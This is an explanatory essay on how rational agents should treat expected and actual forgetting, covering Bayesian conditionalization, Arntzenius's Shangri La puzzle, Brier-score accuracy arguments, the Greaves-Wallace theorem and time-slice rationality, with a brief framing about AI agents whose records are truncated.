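# Expecting to Forget: What Rational Agents Want Their Later Selves to Believe, and What Follows for AI Memory

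## What does it mean for a rational agent to forget?

Decision theorists and philosophers of belief treat forgetting as the loss of information by an agent who may otherwise reason perfectly. The agent must decide what to believe once the memory is gone. If it expects the loss, it can also ask beforehand what it wants its later self to believe. Most work on these questions belongs to Bayesian epistemology, the study of how strongly an agent should believe things and how new evidence should change the strength of those beliefs. Standard Bayesian theory covers learning but not forgetting. Philosophers have worked on this gap since at least the early 1990s, often using invented cases in which someone tampers with a memory. The questions now also matter in practice, because AI agents work from a record of limited length, and the software around them cuts or summarises that record when it grows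 too long.

### Credence, evidence and conditionalization

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Someone with credence 1 in a claim is certain that it is true, someone with credence 0 is certain that it is false, and someone with credence 1/2 is as unsure as one can be. One rough way to give the number a meaning is through betting: a person with credence 0.8 that it will rain should accept a price of $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. (The link is loose, since a person who hates gambling may refuse the ticket at any price.)

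The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two norms that most Bayesians accept. Probabilism concerns credences at a single time. Take a list of possibilities of which exactly one must be true. The agent's credences in them should be non-negative and add up to 1, and its credence in any broader claim should equal the sum of its credences in the possibilities where that claim holds. Conditionalization concerns change over time. When an agent learns some evidence E, and E is everything it learns, it should drop to 0 every possibility that E rules out, and then scale up the rest by a common factor until they add up to 1 again. Writing Cr for the old credences and Cr′ for the new ones, the rule for any claim X is:

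Cr′(X) = Cr(X and E) / Cr(E)

Suppose Anna rolls a fair die under a cup. Her credence that it shows a six is 1/6. A friend peeks and tells her that the number is even, and she is certain the friend is right. Her credences in one, three and five drop to 0. Her credences in two, four and six were 1/6 each, which add up to 1/2, so she doubles each to make the total 1. Her credence in a six is now (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3. She still finds two, four and six equally likely, as she should, because all three are even. Then she lifts the cup and sees a six, and her credence in a six rises to 1.

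The meaning of "evidence" varies in this debate. Schwarz (2008), in *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains*, takes an agent's evidence to be the information available to it from experience, introspection and memory. On that usage, Anna loses evidence when she forgets the roll. Carr (2015), in *Don't Stop Believing*, defends a view on which an agent's evidence includes everything it has ever received, even what it can no longer access. On that view, a forgetful Anna still has her evidence but fails to respond to it. Some of the disagreement about forgetting, but not all, results from this difference in usage.

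### Why certainty is permanent

A year after rolling a die, Anna has forgotten the result, and her credence that it was a six is back to 1/6. The case comes from *Quitting Certainties*, Smith's (2013) review of Michael Titelbaum's book of the same name. Conditionalization cannot produce this change in credence. Under conditionalization, learning E sets the agent's credence in E to Cr(E and E)/Cr(E), which equals 1. Once a claim X has credence 1, no further learning can lower it, because for any new evidence F, Cr(X and F) equals Cr(F), so the new credence in X, Cr(X and F)/Cr(F), is also 1.

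So nothing Anna learns could lower her credence from 1 to 1/6. Learning that she can't remember the roll wouldn't do it, since that is just another F. Learning nothing wouldn't either, because Bayesians usually treat that as conditionalizing on a logical truth, which rules out no possibilities and leaves every credence unchanged. Carr points out that conditionalization can only rule possibilities out, whereas someone who forgets has to regain possibilities she had ruled out.

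A natural suspicion is that the trouble lies in demanding certainty in the first place. In 1965 Richard Jeffrey proposed a looser rule for experiences that make a claim more likely without settling it, as when a gambler looks at a dark sky and becomes more confident that the racecourse will be muddy. If the experience moves the credence in E to some number e, the new credence in X is:

Cr′(X) = Cr(X given E) × e + Cr(X given not-E) × (1 − e)

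This lets the agent learn without having to become certain. But an agent who is already certain of X stays certain, because if its credence in X starts at 1, both conditional credences are 1, and the sum is e + (1 − e) = 1. Had Anna's credence stopped at 0.99, Jeffrey's rule would allow it to fall to 1/6, but the fall would have to be supplied as an input. The rule spreads a given change through the rest of her beliefs but doesn't determine how large a change forgetting should cause.

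Smith thinks it is plainly wrong to call Anna irrational, because forgetting may be a failing but isn't a failing of rationality. Bradley (2020), in *Bayesianism and self-doubt*, avoids calling her irrational by restricting conditionalization to cases where the only change in the agent's position is that it comes to believe E with certainty. Anna's position has changed in another way, so the rule doesn't apply to her and she can't have broken it.

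Bradley's reading suits Anna well, but not every loss of evidence is innocent. Carr describes a man with strong views on whether capital punishment deters crime. He learns of a study that tells against them, then unintentionally forgets it entirely and remains as confident as before. Carr regards this as a standard example of irrationality, and does not excuse the man for forgetting unintentionally, since people do not choose their cognitive biases either. Anna's loss leaves her with no opinion beyond what the fairness of the die supports, while the man's loss protects an opinion that the evidence had undermined. A workable account of forgetting has to allow for both judgments. Philosophers have proposed replacing conditionalization with rules meant to specify how a loss of evidence should affect credence.

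### Losing, replacing and doubting a memory

"Forgetting" covers several changes that call for different treatment. The most ordinary is losing the evidence for a conclusion while keeping the same credence in it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* gives the examples of knowing that an acquaintance is called Fred without being able to recall who said so, and of an email password that feels familiar and works. Philosophers usually credit Gilbert Harman's 1986 work with developing the puzzle about what justifies such beliefs. Often something else supports the belief after the original evidence is forgotten. Schwarz has forgotten how he learned that carbon has atomic number 6, but he is still inclined to judge that it does, and this inclination is a sign that he once learned it. Others appeal to the general reliability of memory.

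Forgetting can also make a person more confident in a belief, if she loses a reason against it but keeps the reasons for it. For example, someone sees boxes in the basement in the morning and later hears from her spouse that the children have carried them all outside. If she then forgets the conversation, her credence that there are boxes in the basement goes back up.

Anna lost both the evidence and the conclusion. So did Bill in an example that William Talbott published in 1991. One evening in March 1989, Bill is eating spaghetti and has no doubt about it, and a year later he has no idea what he ate. Examples like these describe the agent only before and after forgetting. Smith points out that a memory usually fades, so Anna's credence would fall gradually from 1 towards 1/6 over weeks or months. A theory that models forgetting as the deletion of a certainty will get the starting and final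 credences right but may miss the gradual change between them.

A replaced memory is worse than a missing one. Bill can notice that he no longer remembers his dinner and allow for the gap, but a person with a false memory in place of the true one notices no gap, and what she seems to recall misleads her. Philosophers' examples of this are exotic, but milder cases are common. During the twentieth century, psychologists largely gave up the view that memory is a storehouse from which people retrieve items unchanged. They came to think that people store selected fragments and rebuild the past from them, filling in the rest with background knowledge and whatever surrounds them when they recall it. Epistemologists have been slower to change their view, and most of the cases in this literature assume that a memory is either kept intact or lost.

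Finally, an agent whose memory is intact and correct may still have good reason to fear that one of these things has happened. Bradley counts believed memory loss as a separate form of what he calls epistemic deterioration, alongside actual memory loss, impaired reasoning and believed impaired reasoning. The fear is as much a problem for conditionalization as the loss, because an agent who doubts a memory it was once certain of will want to lower its credence from 1, and it cannot do this by conditionalizing.

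### The road to Shangri La

In a story published in 2003, the philosopher Frank Arntzenius describes a traveller whose memory will either be replaced or be left intact but open to doubt. Under an ancient law, people may enter Shangri La only if, once inside, they no longer know which path they took. The traveller and the guardians devise a scheme that satisfies the law. The guardians will toss a fair coin to decide whether she travels by the mountains or by the sea. If it lands heads, she goes by the mountains, sees them along the way, and keeps her memories of the journey for good. If it lands tails, she goes by the sea and enjoys the ocean, but passing through the gate replaces her memory of it with one of a journey by the mountains. She knows all of this with certainty in advance.

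The coin lands heads. Before the toss, her credence that she would go by the mountains was 1/2. Once she is on the path and can see the mountains, it is 1. She then walks through the gate. Nobody interferes with her memory, so she still remembers both the mountains and the scheme. How confident should she now be that she came by the mountains?

Conditionalization gives two different answers, depending on which credences she starts from. If she starts from her credences before the toss, she conditionalizes only on what she now finds in her mind, a memory of mountains. She was certain to have that memory after either heads or tails, so her credence in heads is (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/2. If she starts from her credences on the path, she already has credence 1 in the mountains, and conditionalizing on anything she learns inside the gate cannot lower it.

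There is an argument for each starting point. Her memory would be the same whichever path she had taken, so it is no evidence of which one she took. But she has lost nothing and learned nothing unexpected at the gate, and it is odd to give up a true and well-founded certainty without a new reason. The story slightly favours her losing that certainty, since the scheme satisfies the law only if a traveller who came by the mountains also stops knowing that she did. Arntzenius held that her credence should return to 1/2. Schwarz denies that she has to give up her confidence, and a post on the forum LessWrong, *person moments make sense of anthropics*, argues that Arntzenius's cases require no departure from conditionalization.

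The story also shows the difference between expecting to forget and having forgotten. On the mountain path, the traveller still has her evidence and can use everything she knows to decide which credence it would be best to have beyond the gate. If she could carry a sealed note through, she could record her evidence in it. Once inside, she has to decide which credence to have now, and she can't appeal to her earlier certainty without relying on the memory she has reason to doubt. Before the toss, she expects to end up with a memory of mountains but doesn't know whether it will be true. Schwarz, in *Shangri La Variations* (2022), treats a choice made before the toss and a choice made on the path as separate problems, because the chooser has different information in each.

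An agent can also suffer a loss without expecting it, or the reverse. Bill presumably gave no thought, while eating his spaghetti, to whether he would remember it. The mountain traveller expects trouble at the gate but loses no memory there.

### Measuring accuracy

We need a measure of how good a credence is to say which one would be best for a later self. The usual choice is accuracy, meaning closeness to the truth, and one of the most popular measures of accuracy is the Brier score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) defines it by giving each true claim the value 1 and each false claim the value 0, squaring the difference between that value and the agent's credence, and adding up the squares for all the claims on which the agent has an opinion. The encyclopedia puts a minus sign in front so that higher scores are better. Without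 it, the score is a penalty, and lower is better. For a single question with two possible answers, the two squares are always equal, so it is more common to count only one of them, as McCutcheon notes.

Someone whose credence in rain is 0.8 receives a penalty of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. She can calculate her expected penalty by weighting each penalty by her credence in that outcome, which gives 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. She can do the same for credences she does not hold, still using her 0.8 and 0.2 as the weights.

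| Credence in rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry | Expected penalty, by the lights of someone at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

Her own credence has the lowest expected penalty, and this would be true if her credence were any other number than 0.8. For someone with credence p, the expected penalty of a credence x is p(1 − p) + (x − p)². The first term doesn't depend on x, and the second is zero only when x equals p. A score with this property is called strictly proper. Philosophers say that each probabilistic credence function expects itself to be the most accurate, where "expects" means the weighted average in the last column.

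Some sensible-looking measures don't behave this way. If the penalty were the distance from the truth rather than its square, the person at 0.8 would expect a penalty of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 for her own credence, but only 0.2 for complete certainty of rain. She would have reason to become certain without having learned anything. In 2009, James Joyce used this kind of worry to argue for strict propriety. He held that any probabilistic set of credences is the one rational response to some body of evidence, and that it couldn't be if a person who had those credences expected some other set to do at least as well. Alan Hájek has criticised the argument and Richard Pettigrew has defended it.

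Strict propriety also requires that the weight given to each claim stay the same however the world turns out. An agent may still give more weight to the fundamental constants of physics than to the number of blades of grass on a lawn. Ben Levinstein has argued that the weights sometimes should vary, because the importance of a question can depend on what happens. For example, whether a stranger is happy matters much more to someone who will fall in love with that stranger than to someone who will never meet them.

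To calculate an expected penalty, we have to weight the possible penalties by someone's credences. The person in the rain example has only one set of credences to use, but the traveller to Shangri La has one set before the toss and another on the mountain path. A strictly proper score ranks the credences she might have inside the gate differently depending on which set she uses.

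## Would an agent about to forget want its later self to keep its beliefs?

Usually it would. Suppose an agent cares only about accuracy and can settle now what it will believe once a memory is gone. If it expects to learn nothing relevant in the meantime, it will expect its present credence to be the most accurate one for its later self to hold, even though the later self will no longer have the reasons behind it. The answer changes if the agent must choose before it has the information it will later lose.

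### What reverting costs

A sailor tells Anna that the ferry crews are planning a strike, and she now has credence 0.9 that they will strike tomorrow. She is about to take a drug that will erase her memory of the conversation. The rest of her evidence supports a credence of 0.5. Suppose she can choose before taking the drug which credence she will have when it wears off, and all she wants is for that credence to be accurate.

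She has to judge the options by her present credences, including her credence of 0.9 that the crews will strike. If her later self retains 0.9, the Brier penalty will be 0.01 if the crews strike and 0.81 if they don't, so the expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. If her later self reverts to 0.5, the penalty will be 0.25 whatever the crews do, which is nearly three times the expected penalty for retaining 0.9.

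The calculation works for any numbers. If p is the credence she has now and q the credence she will have later, the expected penalty is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

This is the formula that shows the Brier score is strictly proper, except that q is now a credence she will actually have. Ending up at q rather than p raises her expected Brier score by (p − q)². For Anna, the increase is 0.4² = 0.16, from 0.09 to 0.25.

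The expected loss in accuracy is the square of the change in Anna's confidence, so she would hardly mind a small drift. Slipping from 0.9 to 0.85 adds an expected loss of only 0.0025. She also doesn't want her later self to be surer than she is, since certainty of a strike would add 0.01. Her choice may turn out badly, because if the crews report for work as usual, a later self at 0.5 would have scored much better than one at 0.9. The calculation already includes the one-in-ten chance she gives to that outcome. Other strictly proper scores give a different expected loss but lead to the same choice.

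The argument holds even if Anna doesn't care about accuracy for its own sake. Suppose that, after the drug wears off, someone offers her a ticket that pays $100 if the crews strike. Her present credence makes the ticket worth $90, so she wants her later self to buy it at $70. If her later self has reverted to a credence of 0.5, it would value the ticket at $50 and refuse, giving up an expected gain of $20. Reverting does harm only when the price is between $50 and $90, because at other prices both selves would make the same choice. If every price from $0 to $100 is equally likely, the chance of a price in that range is 0.4 and the average gain she would miss is $20, so her expected loss is $8. In general, for a present credence p and a later credence q, the expected loss is $100 × (p − q)²/2, which is proportional to the increase she expects in her Brier score.

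Schoenfield (2015), in *Bridging Rationality and Accuracy*, borrows Allan Gibbard's term "guidance value" for how well a set of credences guides choices made for the sake of other things. Building on a result of Mark Schervish's, Gibbard showed that the credences with the highest guidance value are the ones that maximise expected accuracy on a strictly proper score. An agent who expects to make bets or plans later therefore has a practical reason to want what an agent who values accuracy wants. (There are exceptions, where what helps is the content of a belief and not its accuracy, as when a nervous speaker does better for believing that the audience likes her.)

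### Choosing on the path and choosing before the toss

Anna chooses after she has heard the sailor. Schwarz gives six versions of a story about a traveller whose path to Shangri La depends on a fair coin, and varies when she chooses and what she can choose. In the first four, she chooses an update disposition, a standing tendency to adopt a particular credence in response to each possible input. She wants her beliefs about the path to be as accurate as possible once she is inside the gate.

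In case I, she is on the mountain path, knows it, and expects no surprises at the gate. She should plan to stay confident that she came by the mountains, for the same reason that Anna should plan to keep her confidence at 0.9.

In case II she is on the sea path and knows that, once inside, she will have vivid memories of mountains. She should plan to stay confident that she came by the sea. Such memories would normally be evidence against this, but an experience supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. She knows in advance that she will have these memories even though she came by the sea.

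In Case III, she is back on the mountain path, but passing through the gate will make her beliefs about the journey insensitive to what she believed before, so she can no longer choose the disposition "believe whatever I believed on the path". Her later credence has to depend on her new evidence alone, which would be the same on either path. She should still plan to be confident that she came by the mountains, because the disposition "believe in the mountains, whatever I see" is open to her and she expects it to make her later self accurate. It would badly mislead a traveller who had come by the sea, but she knows that she isn't that traveller. According to Schwarz, it makes no difference that she could easily have been, had the coin landed the other way.

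In case IV the gate works the same way, but she has to choose before the coin toss, so every disposition open to her gives the same credence after heads as after tails. The table shows the Brier penalties for three of these dispositions and the penalty she expects from each at two different times.

| Fixed credence in the mountains | Penalty if she came by the mountains | Penalty if she came by the sea | Expected penalty before the toss | Expected penalty on the mountain path |
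|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

The best choice is 1/2 before the toss and 1 when she is on the mountain path. Only what she knows when she chooses has changed, since the gate, the scoring rule and the available dispositions are the same in both cases.

The disposition the traveller should choose on the mountain path would be a gamble if she chose it before the toss. *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality* (Schwarz, 2025) describes an agent disposed to become certain of one particular state of the world no matter what it learns. If that state happens to be the actual one, the agent's beliefs will be perfectly accurate, but only by luck, and the agent doesn't seem rational. The traveller on the mountain path isn't relying on luck, because she has seen the mountains.

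A traveller who chooses 1/2 before the toss knows that, once she sets out on either path, she will wish she had chosen certainty about that path. Schwarz finds nothing wrong with this, because a decision that is rational given some information is often irrational given more. The traveller's earlier and later selves still want the same thing. She settles for 1/2 only because she has to decide before the toss, and she would gladly leave the decision to her self on the path, who would choose certainty about the mountains after heads and about the sea after tails, for an expected penalty of 0.

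### The robot's designers

In case V the traveller is a robot. Its designers know that a coin will decide its path and that the gate will wipe any record of the path from its memory. They want its memory afterwards to be as accurate as possible. If the coin lands heads, the best design makes the robot certain of the mountains, and if it lands tails, the best design makes it certain of the sea. Since the designers don't know how the coin will land, they would do best to leave the robot unsure. Schwarz then asks why the designers' ignorance should affect which design is in fact the best.

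In Case VI, Schwarz asks which design would make the robot rational. The most accurate robot would be certain of every truth, but that is far more than anyone means by rationality. Intuitively, whether an agent's beliefs are rational depends only on how it has responded to its evidence. Schwarz therefore proposes to judge designs from the standpoint of an ur-prior, a hypothetical starting credence function that reflects no contingent evidence. Because the accuracy measure is proper, the robot should start with the ur-prior and conditionalize on what it learns until it reaches the gate, where it no longer can. The robot will be in the same state there whichever path it took, and the ur-prior assigns the two paths equal probability, so the robot should become unsure which one it took.

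Schwarz suggests on this basis that an ideal agent would keep its knowledge of the path, while a rational agent in the robot's situation would lose it. Oddly, this implies that the traveller in case III should plan to update her beliefs irrationally. While on the mountain path, she should plan for her later self to be confident that she took it, but by the standard of the ur-prior that later self should be unsure which path she took.

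### The theorem about planning

Anna expects no new evidence while the drug works, so she has only one later credence to choose. An agent who expects to learn something must choose a response to each thing it might learn. In *Justifying conditionalisation* (2006), Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved which set of responses has the highest expected accuracy. Their theorem is the main result in this area, and it also shows what an agent loses by forgetting.

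The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the result in terms of updating plans, which assign a credence function to each possible state of the world. A plan is available if it assigns the same credences to any two states in which the agent's evidence will be the same. Suppose the accuracy measure is strictly proper and the agent will learn which member of a partition is true, where a partition is a list of possibilities of which exactly one holds. Then the available plans with the highest expected accuracy are exactly the plans to conditionalize.

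Without the restriction to available plans, conditionalization would do worse than the plan of being certain of whatever is true. An agent can't follow that plan because it would require information the agent doesn't have.

Schwarz gives a short version of the proof. Sort the possible states into groups according to the evidence E that the agent would receive in them. An available plan has to prescribe a single credence function, plan(E), for each group. Writing A(c, w) for the accuracy of credences c in state w, the expected accuracy of the plan is:

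Σ over E of Cr(E) × [Σ over w in E of Cr(w given E) × A(plan(E), w)]

The part in square brackets is the accuracy the agent expects from plan(E) on the supposition that E is true. By strict propriety, only the agent's old credences conditional on E maximise it. The agent can maximise each group separately, so a plan that adopts these credences for every E has the highest total.

Suppose a friend will look at Anna's die under the cup and tell her whether the number is even or odd, and Anna wants an accurate credence that it is a six. If she plans to conditionalize, she will go to 1/3 on hearing "even" and to 0 on hearing "odd", and her expected Brier penalty is 1/2 × (1/3 × 2/3) + 1/2 × 0, or about 0.111. If she plans to overreact and go to 1/2 on hearing "even", the expected penalty is 0.125. If she plans to ignore her friend and stay at 1/6, it is about 0.139.

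Now suppose Anna will have to state her credence after she has forgotten what her friend said. She will then have the same information whether she heard "even" or "odd", so any plan she can carry out has to give the same credence in both cases. The best such credence is 1/6, with an expected penalty of 0.139. The proof still works, but the groups have merged, so it no longer covers plans that respond to what she heard.

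This result holds only if "evidence" in the definition of an available plan means evidence the agent can still use. On Carr's view, an agent's evidence includes evidence the agent can no longer access, so Anna's evidence would still differ between the two cases. The definition would then count a plan as available even though Anna cannot follow it.

The proof gives both of the traveller's answers in Shangri La. The mountain states and the sea states fall into one group whether she plans before the toss or on the mountain path. Before the toss, the best credence in the mountains for that group is 1/2. On the mountain path, all of her credence is already on the mountains, so the best credence is 1. The theorem ranks plans relative to the planner's credences, and it doesn't determine which of the traveller's two sets of credences to plan with.

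Besides availability, the theorem requires that the things the agent might learn form a partition and that the agent be certain that whatever it learns is true, as Schoenfield (2017) points out in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*. Ordinary learning often fails the first of these two conditions. For example, someone about to turn on the radio might learn that it is raining in Singapore, but it might also be raining there without her learning of it. Schoenfield proves that, in general, the plan with the highest expected accuracy is to conditionalize on the fact that one has learned E rather than on E itself. The two plans are the same when both conditions hold.

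The difference matters for anyone who might have a false memory. Suppose we count the traveller's apparent memory inside the gate as something she learns there. If she conditionalizes her credences from before the toss on "I came by the mountains", she becomes certain of it, and she would have become just as certain if she had come by the sea. If she conditionalizes on having received that memory, which she was certain to receive on either path, her credence that she came by the mountains stays at 1/2.

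### Plans to follow and plans to make

Greaves and Wallace's theorem is about planning, and an agent may fail to carry out her plan. Before the traveller tosses her coin, she might resolve to remember which path she takes. Her beliefs would be perfectly accurate if she could keep that resolution, but she can't. The dispute over the theorem is partly about how to treat plans that an agent can't carry out.

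Schoenfield considers a pilot who works out that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then learns that she is flying at an altitude where lack of oxygen impairs reasoning. People at that altitude get such calculations right only half the time. The altitude doesn't change how much fuel she has, so the best plan to follow, if she could be sure of following it, is to believe whatever the gauges and maps actually support. But a pilot who tries to follow that plan may well make a mistake and trust the result, so the best plan to make might be to suspend judgment about any calculation done in the air. Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, compares the pilot to a person who is always late and who should plan to leave at 10 if she needs to leave at 10:15.

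Schoenfield proposes on these grounds that the rational plan is the one with the best expected results, given that the agent who makes it may fail to carry it out. Robert Steel holds a similar view, and both think the rational plan is sometimes not to conditionalize.

Topey argues in *Best Laid Plans* that the change of standard makes no difference. A plan is available only if the agent can reasonably be sure of carrying it out, so the agent's limits determine which plans are available. Making an available plan has the same expected accuracy as following it. If a plan is unavailable, the agent expects to do something else instead. The agent can bring that outcome about, so it counts as an available plan too, and it can't have higher expected accuracy than the best available plan. Topey thinks the real disagreement is over how idealised the agent should be. Greaves and Wallace assume an agent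 whose only limitation is a lack of information about the world.

The forgetful traveller seems to support Topey. Suppose she resolves, before the toss, to trust whatever she remembers of the journey. In Arntzenius's story she will remember mountains whichever path she takes, so she will end up certain that she came by the mountains, with an expected penalty of 0.5. Planning to be unsure has an expected penalty of 0.25. We can say that trusting her memory was a bad plan, or that she could never have planned to track the true path and trusting her memory only looked like a way to do so. Either way, she should plan to be unsure.

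Horowitz objects to any defence of conditionalization that relies on planning. We naturally judge a plan by how well things go when someone carries it out, and a planner can often foresee facts about that situation that she won't be aware of when she is in it. For example, suppose Horowitz is choosing between a red and a spotted salamander as a pet, and will pick whichever one you believe it will be, or toss a coin if you are undecided. If you plan to stay at 1/2, your penalty will be 0.25. If you plan to become certain that the salamander is red, your penalty will be 0, because your certainty will make it true. Yet becoming certain for no reason looks irrational. Horowitz concludes that conditionalization is a bad plan but a good disposition, since we judge a disposition from outside, by whether the agent responds sensibly to what it has learned and to nothing more.

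That conclusion fits the traveller in case III quite well. She plans with knowledge that her later self can't use, so her best plan differs from the one her later self could work out.

### What has to be true for the argument to work

When Anna compares 0.9 with 0.5, she uses 0.9 as the weight in her calculation, so the result is only as reliable as that credence. Suppose she knows that sailors in this harbour invent strikes to amuse visitors, but has failed to take this into account. 0.9 still comes out ahead in the calculation, but she has good reason to correct her credence before she arranges to keep it.

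Even when Anna trusts her credence, she prefers it only to any other particular number. She doesn't have to prefer it to whatever she would believe after telephoning the ferry company. If the company would certainly tell her the truth about tomorrow, the call would reduce her expected penalty from 0.09 to 0. An agent can want to retain a belief and also want to replace it with a better-informed one. If Anna expects to make the call after the drug wears off, she should want her later self to start from 0.9 and conditionalize on the answer.

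The derivation also treats the truth of the claim as independent of what she ends up believing, an assumption that fails in Horowitz's salamander case. A belief can also affect other beliefs. Schwarz imagines someone who will lose all her geographical knowledge tonight unless she now becomes confident that the moon is made of cheese. She should refuse if only her belief about the moon counts, but perhaps accept if all her future beliefs do. Schwarz doesn't claim to know how to resolve such cases.

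The two selves must also want the same thing. An earlier self has no reason to weaken a credence it trusts if it wants its later self to be accurate, but it may have a reason if it wants its later self to be hopeful or to enjoy a detective novel a second time.

The hardest assumption to meet is that the earlier self can control the later credence. Schwarz stipulates that the traveller can, and Schoenfield's examples include a game show whose host hands out pills that produce a chosen credence. People usually can't decide what they will believe tomorrow. They can leave a note, but a note only gives the later self evidence, which it may doubt or misread.

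In case III, the disposition works much like a note. The gate erases the traveller's beliefs about her path, but it leaves the disposition she chose moments earlier because of those beliefs. That disposition carries one piece of information into Shangri La, which is the path she was on when she chose it. If the gate reset her dispositions too, she would have nothing to decide.

### Whether the retained belief is rational

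Even if the earlier self is right to want a belief, it doesn't obviously follow that the later self is right to have it. Arguments for conditionalization often need a premise to connect the two. Topey calls it Follow-Through: if an agent ought to plan to update by some rule when certain evidence arrives, then it ought to update by that rule when it does. Greaves and Wallace's proof doesn't supply this premise. Once the evidence arrives, the agent knows that its old credences didn't take all of its evidence into account, and it isn't obvious why it should still follow a plan based on them.

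Some philosophers have tried to do without the premise. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew have the agent choose its new credences after the evidence arrives. The agent uses its old credences to calculate expected accuracy, but counts only the states in which the evidence is true. Dmitri Gallow's related proposal counts all the states, but gives every credence function the same neutral score in states that the evidence rules out. Neither proposal helps much with forgetting, because both require the agent to consult its earlier credences, which it may have forgotten.

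Shangri La is a problem for any simple extension of Follow-Through to forgetting. Before the toss, the traveller should plan to have credence 1/2 that she came by the mountains, but once she is on the mountain path, she should plan to have credence 1. If every plan she ought to make were binding, her later self would have to have both credences at once, so the extension needs a rule for which plan is binding.

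One option is to give authority to the plan of an agent with no information about how things have turned out. This is Schwarz's standard in case VI. *Bridging Rationality and Accuracy* describes a similar standard, which Schoenfield finds behind much work on accuracy but questions. It imagines a perfectly rational agent with no empirical information, who programs a robot to respond to each possible body of evidence. The programmer would have to give the robot the same credence inside the gate whichever path it had taken, and would choose 1/2. By this standard, the traveller in case III is right to want her later self to be confident, but it is irrational for her later self to be confident.

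Schwarz compares the situation to one in which you know more than someone else and can decide how their credences will change. You would make them confident of what you know, even though their own evidence gave them no reason to be. In case III, your better-informed earlier self does this favour for your later self, which makes planning to be irrational seem much less paradoxical.

The other option is to give authority to the latest plan, because the traveller knew most when she made it. In favour of this, Schwarz thinks that the later self in case III still knows that she came by the mountains. Her belief is true, and she formed it on excellent grounds. She may have no evidence for it any more, in which case she has knowledge without evidence. It is awkward to say of one and the same belief that it is knowledge and that a rational agent would have given it up. (Schwarz's 2025 paper goes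 further towards retention, allowing earlier beliefs as well as present evidence to bear on what it is rational to believe.)

On balance, the earlier self's wish is not enough to make the later belief rational. A person could want her later self to keep a belief, and be able to ensure that it does, yet leave that later self with no way to tell the belief from a baseless hunch. But the wish can become a reason if the later self knows about it. Schwarz gets knowledge without evidence only by supposing that the traveller can't observe her own beliefs. If she can observe them, and remembers that on the path she set what she would later believe, aiming for accuracy, then finding herself sure of the mountains is excellent evidence that she came that way, because on the sea path she would have made herself sure of the sea. Similarly, if Anna wakes up with credence 0.9 in a strike and no idea why,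 but knows about the drug and the choice she made before taking it, she can treat the 0.9 as the considered opinion of someone who had heard more than she now remembers.

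## Once the memory is gone, what should the later self believe?

Philosophers give two main answers. Evidentialists hold that the later self should believe whatever its present evidence supports, so if it loses its evidence for a claim, it should also lose confidence in that claim. Conservatives hold that it should stay as confident as it was until it learns something that bears on the claim. The answers rarely differ in everyday life, because someone who forgets how she learned something usually still has other evidence for it. They differ in Shangri La, where a traveller who came by the mountains would have the same memory if she had come by the sea.

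### Believing what the present evidence supports

Arntzenius argued that this traveller should revert to a credence of 1/2, because the only relevant fact she has is that the coin was fair. In *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains*, Schwarz agrees that her evidence is neutral but denies that her credence must therefore be 1/2. Arntzenius's argument requires what Schwarz calls the Present Evidence Principle, that an agent's evidence at a given time settles what it should believe at that time. Schwarz prefers a weaker principle that allows earlier evidence to count too.

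Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, defends the idea behind the stronger principle. He compares Fickle Frank, a physicist who changes his favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics several times in a day without learning anything new, with a group of physicists who disagree with one another about the same question. Frank seems irrational and the group doesn't. Hedden thinks this is because of their evidence, and not because a person has a special duty to agree with herself over time. The physicists in the group can rationally disagree because they have different evidence, and if they all had the same evidence they would have to agree. Frank's evidence stays the same all day, so his beliefs should too.

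Hedden calls his theory time-slice rationality, where a time-slice is a person at a single moment. It has two parts. First, the attitudes you ought to have at one time don't depend directly on the attitudes you have at other times. Second, you should treat your beliefs about your own past or future attitudes the same way you treat your beliefs about other people's attitudes. On this view, you should decide whether to trust your past self as you would decide whether to trust anyone else. Sarah Moss uses "time-slice epistemology" for the view that an agent's mental state at a time fully determines whether the agent is rational at that time.

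Hedden's main argument comes from puzzles about personal identity. A machine in New York scans a woman, vaporises her body and builds two exact copies, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original. Hedden thinks we can work out what the Los Angeles copy should believe from her evidence, without settling that question. But conditionalization ties a person's new credences to that same person's old ones, so it applies to the copy only if she is the woman who entered the machine.

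He adds an argument from internalism, the view that rationality depends on what is going on inside the agent's mind. If being rational means believing sensibly given your perspective, and your perspective is your present mental state, then a past event that has left no trace in your mind is as irrelevant as a distant event you can't detect. He therefore agrees with Arntzenius about Shangri La. He also denies that the traveller still knows how she came. If the coin had landed the other way, she would have been just as sure that she came by the mountains, and she would have been wrong, so her belief could too easily have been false to count as knowledge.

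This theory needs something to stop Frank from drifting between opinions that his evidence equally allows. Hedden solves this by claiming that no body of evidence allows more than one. This is a strong claim, and he concedes that nobody has found formal principles that pick out the one correct response to every body of evidence.

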